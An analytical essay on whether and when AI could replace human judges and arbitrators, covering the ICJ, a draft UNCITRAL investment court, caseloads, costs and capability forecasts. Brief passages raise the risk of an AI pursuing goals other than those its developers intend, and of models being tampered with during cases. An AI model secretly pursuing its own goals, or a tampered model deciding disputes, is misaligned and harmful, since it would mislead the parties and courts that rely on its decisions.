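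An AI system can fully take over a case only when every reason for keeping a human judge on that case has lapsed. The chance of that happening by a given year therefore can't exceed the chance that the most durable reason has lapsed by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by 2032 there is a 90% chance that AI judges better than people, a 50% chance that outsiders can check it properly, and a 2% chance that the law allows it to sit at the ICJ. The chance of all three is at most 2%, however good the models become. In a commercial arbitration with a well-chosen seat, the legal figure might be 60%. The combined chance would then be 27% if the three were independent and at most 50% if they were positively correlated.

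### Capability forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027.

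Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends. Their main model gave a median date of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. A straight-line projection gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the growth in the speed-up that engineers report gave mid-2028.

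One of their methods uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Each extra point on the index now seems to speed up software research more than the last one did. Projecting that trend gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping researchers a year ago.

These dates have shifted considerably. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 update put superintelligence in 2034, compared with 2027 in its original scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By the spring, one member had moved the date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted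 in the original scenario, and they later raised the figure to roughly 75%.

Most other forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that expert forecasters of world events underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. An arbitral institution could reasonably plan for AI to start outperforming good arbitrators on most measurable tasks between 2027 and the early 2030s.

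The forecasts leave out much of what matters for adjudication, partly because they draw mainly on software and AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that their group's model originally relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and admit that nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. A programmer can test a program by running it, but there is no comparable test for a finding of genocidal intent. Progress on applying open-ended legal standards may be slower than progress on code, or just as fast but harder to demonstrate.

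Skill also doesn't confer the authority to judge. An ICJ judge whose term ends in February 2027 will be just as able afterwards, but will have no power to take up a new case. An AI system that beat experts at legal tasks would be a strong candidate for the job, but states or parties would still have to appoint it.

One of the reasons for human judges could even become stronger as AI becomes more capable. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If they are right, AI could outscore arbitrators on every test years before anyone could show a losing government that the system was not pursuing some other goal.

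### The pace of courts

The five ICJ judges elected in November 2026 take office on 6 February 2027, according to WAM's *UN elects five judges to International Court of Justice* (2026), and will serve until 2036. States will fill five more seats in each of 2029, 2032 and 2035, so under the present Statute humans will sit on the court until at least 2045.

Cases also move slowly. South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ sets next phase of South Africa’s Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports that South Africa's next written pleading is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029. The court has not set a hearing date. In the Rohingya case, the hearing came 13 months after the last written pleadings, and the judgment almost ten months after that. With the same gaps, South Africa's case would be heard in mid-2030 and decided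 in spring 2031.

The judges account for little of that time. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* reports that South Africa asked for another round of pleadings because the case was complex and Israel's defence was long. Israel thought the round unnecessary but wanted the same 18 months if South Africa got them. On the projected dates, deliberation would take about ten of 87 months, so deciding overnight would shorten the case by about a ninth. AI could save more time by helping the two legal teams write faster, but respondent governments seldom want to hurry.

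The judges elected in 2026 will probably hear the case. According to Ynet's *'Troubling résumés'*, Israel's ambassador to the UN has already questioned whether some of them could be impartial, since one, as a Jordanian diplomat, had accused Israel of ethnic cleansing and others had advised governments in related proceedings. Complaints like this make some states more open to alternatives, but two hostile governments would find it at least as hard to agree on an AI model as on judges.

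### The proposed investment court

States have a rare chance to decide who may judge investment disputes because they are designing a new court. UNCITRAL began work on reforming investor-state arbitration in 2017. CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, describes the most ambitious idea, an EU proposal for a permanent court with an appeal body.

UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025), the latest published draft, assumes human judges throughout and does not mention AI. Like the ICJ Statute, it requires "persons of high moral character" with recognised competence and does not allow two members of the same nationality. Governments would nominate "individuals", a screening committee would check them, and the member states would elect them for a single term, provisionally nine years. Panels, normally of three members, would decide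 by majority, sign the decision and give reasons.

This wording would be very hard to change later, because the draft requires every member state to ratify an amendment. The draft is more flexible about using AI for assistance and drafting. The member states' conference could adopt regulations on judges' conduct, and either the conference or the tribunal would write the procedural rules. The conference would seek consensus but could decide by a four-fifths vote if that failed. A government that wants human judges but expects AI to improve should therefore ask for an explicit human requirement in the statute and put the rules on AI tools in the regulations. A government that wants to keep full delegation open for small claims would have to get an exception into the statute now.

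It has little time left to do so. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) schedules the draft for discussion in Vienna from 11 to 15 January 2027 and sets March as the target for final texts, if progress allows. Delegates have reserved their positions on whether to create the court and whether to join it. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026) reports that basic questions are still under discussion, including whether the court should hear disputes between states. UNCITRAL is also studying AI tools in arbitration, but *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by ICLRC, a Russian research centre that attended the July session, describes that study as a separate project.

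If states adopted the statute in late 2027 and ratified it as quickly as they ratified the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which took four years to enter into force, the investment court could open in about 2032. Its first full-term members would sit until about 2041. The wording delegates choose in 2027 would then determine who decides these cases for at least 14 years.

### Caseload and cost

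Supporters of AI judges expect heavy caseloads to force courts and tribunals to adopt them. The pressure is real, but it is greatest in small disputes, not in the cases that defenders of human judges care about most. *全国仲裁案件标的总额连续三年突破万亿元* (何 and 邹, Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's 285 arbitration institutions accepted 956,000 cases in 2025, up 24.5% in a year. At that rate the number would double in a little over three years. The average case was worth about 1.5 million yuan, about 5% less than the year before.

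ICSID, by contrast, registered 60 new cases in the year to June 2026, down from 67, but administered a record 363, according to Mondaq's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). Much of that caseload is due to how long cases last. Mondaq's *ICSID's Landmark First Study Of Contract-based Arbitration* reports an average of 47 months from registration. At 60 new cases a year, about 235 would be open at any time (60 × 47/12), and halving the average length would halve that number.

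Challenges to awards add to the caseload. ICSID counted 109 registrations in fiscal 2025, including requests for remedies after an award, which implies about 42 such requests. AI could increase that number. Practitioners interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) linked AI to a rise in challenges to awards.

ICSID parties have little financial reason to replace arbitrators with AI. A 2021 study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Allen & Overy put average costs at about $6.4 million for the investor, $4.7 million for the state and $1 million for the tribunal. The tribunal's share is roughly 8% of the total, so replacing it with a free AI would save much less than using AI to cut the lawyers' bills by a quarter. For a $25,000 claim the arbitrator's fee matters far more, which helps to explain why the American Arbitration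 Association began with small claims.

Lower legal costs might also lead to more claims. An investor with a 40% chance of winning who must spend $6.4 million needs a claim worth at least $16 million to break even. If AI halved the cost, that threshold would fall to $8 million. Nobody appears to have counted AI-written investment claims, but the fall in new ICSID cases suggests no surge has begun.

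Institutions can also respond to pressure by making human procedures faster. Requests at the Milan Chamber of Arbitration rose 47% in 2025, but its ordinary cases got shorter, averaging 11.9 months, according to the chamber's *Beyond Judgements. Toward solutions*.

### From small cases to large ones

The limit on a simplified procedure can rise slowly, as it has at the International Chamber of Commerce. In 2017 the Chamber introduced a fast track, normally with one arbitrator, for disputes up to $2 million. It later raised the limit to $3 million, and its 2026 rules raise it to $4 million, according to Mondaq's *ICC 2025 Arbitration Statistics*, so the limit took nine years to double. The Chamber's median new case is worth $5 million, according to Mondaq's *What The ICC’s 2025 Statistics Tell Us*, which is 200 times the $25,000 limit that the AI Arbitrator had in May 2026. The AI Arbitrator's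 limit would have to double between seven and eight times to reach that median, which would take about 69 years at the Chamber's pace but less than eight if the limit doubled every year.

Whether a procedure applies by default affects its use more than the value limit does. Of the 169 cases on the Chamber's fast track in 2025, 158 went there automatically and 11 because the parties had opted in. An AI procedure that both sides must choose will probably spread slowly even if it works well. If an institution made AI drafting the default below a certain value and let either side opt out, use could grow very quickly.

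Good results in small cases would not prove that AI can decide large ones. Suppose a system decides each issue correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get every issue right in 94% of cases with three issues, but in only 45% of cases with 40. The same arithmetic applies to human tribunals, and some errors don't change the result. But large cases also bring live witnesses, vaguer standards and opponents who can afford to rehearse their arguments against the model.

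An institution could test whether AI's performance on easier cases carries over to harder ones. It could sort finished cases by number of issues, length of record and use of witnesses, have AI decide them all, and check whether experts' preference for the human award grows with difficulty. It would need about 200 cases in each of two groups to detect a fall in the AI's success rate from 90% to 80%. Sorting only by the amount in dispute would be misleading, because a $40 million unpaid invoice may be easier to decide than a $200,000 argument over who delayed a building.

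No institution appears to have published such a test. Until one does, the best evidence that AI can handle a large case will come from arbitrators who use it on parts of large cases and check the results.

### A claim filed in January 2027

A hypothetical mining company registers a $300 million claim at ICSID under a 1990s treaty in January 2027, because a government has cancelled its licence. At ICSID's average pace, the tribunal would issue its award in December 2030. Apart from that date, every entry in the table is the writer's estimate. The last column gives the chance that AI writes the first version and the arbitrators adopt it, with or without changes.

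| Stage | When | Most likely use of AI by the tribunal | Chance that AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the tribunal | 2027 | Assistance: checks for conflicts of interest | Not applicable |
| Procedural orders | 2027–2029 | Drafting of routine orders | 70% |
| Timelines and summaries of evidence | 2028–2029 | Drafting, with the parties' corrections | 80% |
| Hearing | Late 2029 | Assistance: transcripts, translation, comparing testimony with the file | Not applicable |
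| Award: history and the parties' arguments | 2030 | Drafting | 75% |
| Award: compensation | 2030 | Drafting of calculations from assumptions the arbitrators choose | 60% |
| Award: whether the state broke the treaty | 2030 | Assistance: criticism of the arbitrators' draft | 25% |
| Deciding who wins | 2030 | Assistance | 10% |
| Annulment, if the loser applies | 2031–2033 | Assistance | 10% |

The chance of full delegation at any stage that affects the outcome is below 1%. If the forecasts are roughly right, AI will be better than most arbitrators at legal analysis well before the hearing, but the treaty's offer of arbitration and the ICSID Convention's requirements for arbitrators will be the same as on the day the company filed. Either side could block a change, and by 2030 one of them will probably expect to lose and prefer a procedure that leaves room for a later challenge.

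The arbitrators would also have little to gain. Suppose that letting AI decide saved $300,000 in fees, and that annulment meant repeating a $12 million case. A 2.5 percentage point increase in the risk of annulment would cancel the saving, even without counting the years lost.

The parties can still prepare for better models. In its first procedural order, in 2027, the tribunal could list the permitted uses of AI and set a date shortly before the hearing to review the list. The parties can agree more easily at the start of the case, when neither knows who is winning.

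### Signs that a reason is weakening

In the writer's judgement, each range in the table has roughly an even chance of containing the year the sign first appears. All the dates and the entries marked with an asterisk are estimates.

| Reason for human judges | Change that would weaken it | Observable sign | Slowest obstacle | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans judge better | AI matches good tribunals on whole cases, including complex ones | An institution publishes blind comparisons covering several hundred cases | Finding complex cases that models have not seen* | 2028–2031 |
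| Humans can be checked and trusted | Courts run their own models and outsiders can detect tampering | Two opposing governments accept the same audit | Agreement on who audits* | 2031–2038 |
| The law requires humans: commercial arbitration | Courts accept AI decisions as awards | A national supreme court enforces an award that no human decided | A loser must first challenge one and exhaust its appeals | 2031–2037 |
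| The law requires humans: ICJ | States amend the Statute | The General Assembly adopts an amendment | Ratification, including by all five permanent Security Council members | After 2050 |
| Losing states obey only humans | A state complies with an AI decision it dislikes | A government pays or withdraws after losing to an AI system | Two states must first agree to try it* | 2033–2042 |
| People are owed a human judge | Those with most at stake freely choose AI | Applicants who could have a prompt human ruling choose AI instead | A disagreement of principle that no test settles* | No date |

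The range for checking and trust is the least certain. Better tools for inspecting models could shorten it by years, but a hidden flaw in a widely used model could lengthen it by even more. The estimate in the ICJ row is the most certain, because letting AI decide the court's cases would require amending a treaty, which any one of five governments can block. Sir Geoffrey Vos's forecast that AI will inevitably decide some cases concerns only national courts and consenting commercial parties.

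Some events would strengthen the case for human judges. If a government or company were caught altering a model during a case, people would trust every AI tribunal less, including those using a different model, and agreement on audits would probably take at least five years longer. If a court annulled a billion-dollar award because AI had drafted the reasoning, institutions would restrict AI drafting within months, even if the result had been right. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would push back the date in the first row but might bring forward the date in the second, because researchers would have more time to learn how to check the models.

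Setbacks can spread much faster than reforms. In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Slovakia and the Dutch insurer Achmea, that the arbitration clause in a treaty between two EU states was incompatible with EU law. By May 2020, the ruling had led 23 member states to sign an agreement to end more than a hundred treaties between themselves, which governments had built up over several decades. A similar ruling against AI awards in a major seat such as Paris or London could delay the commercial arbitration date by a decade, whereas a favourable one would bind only the courts of that country.
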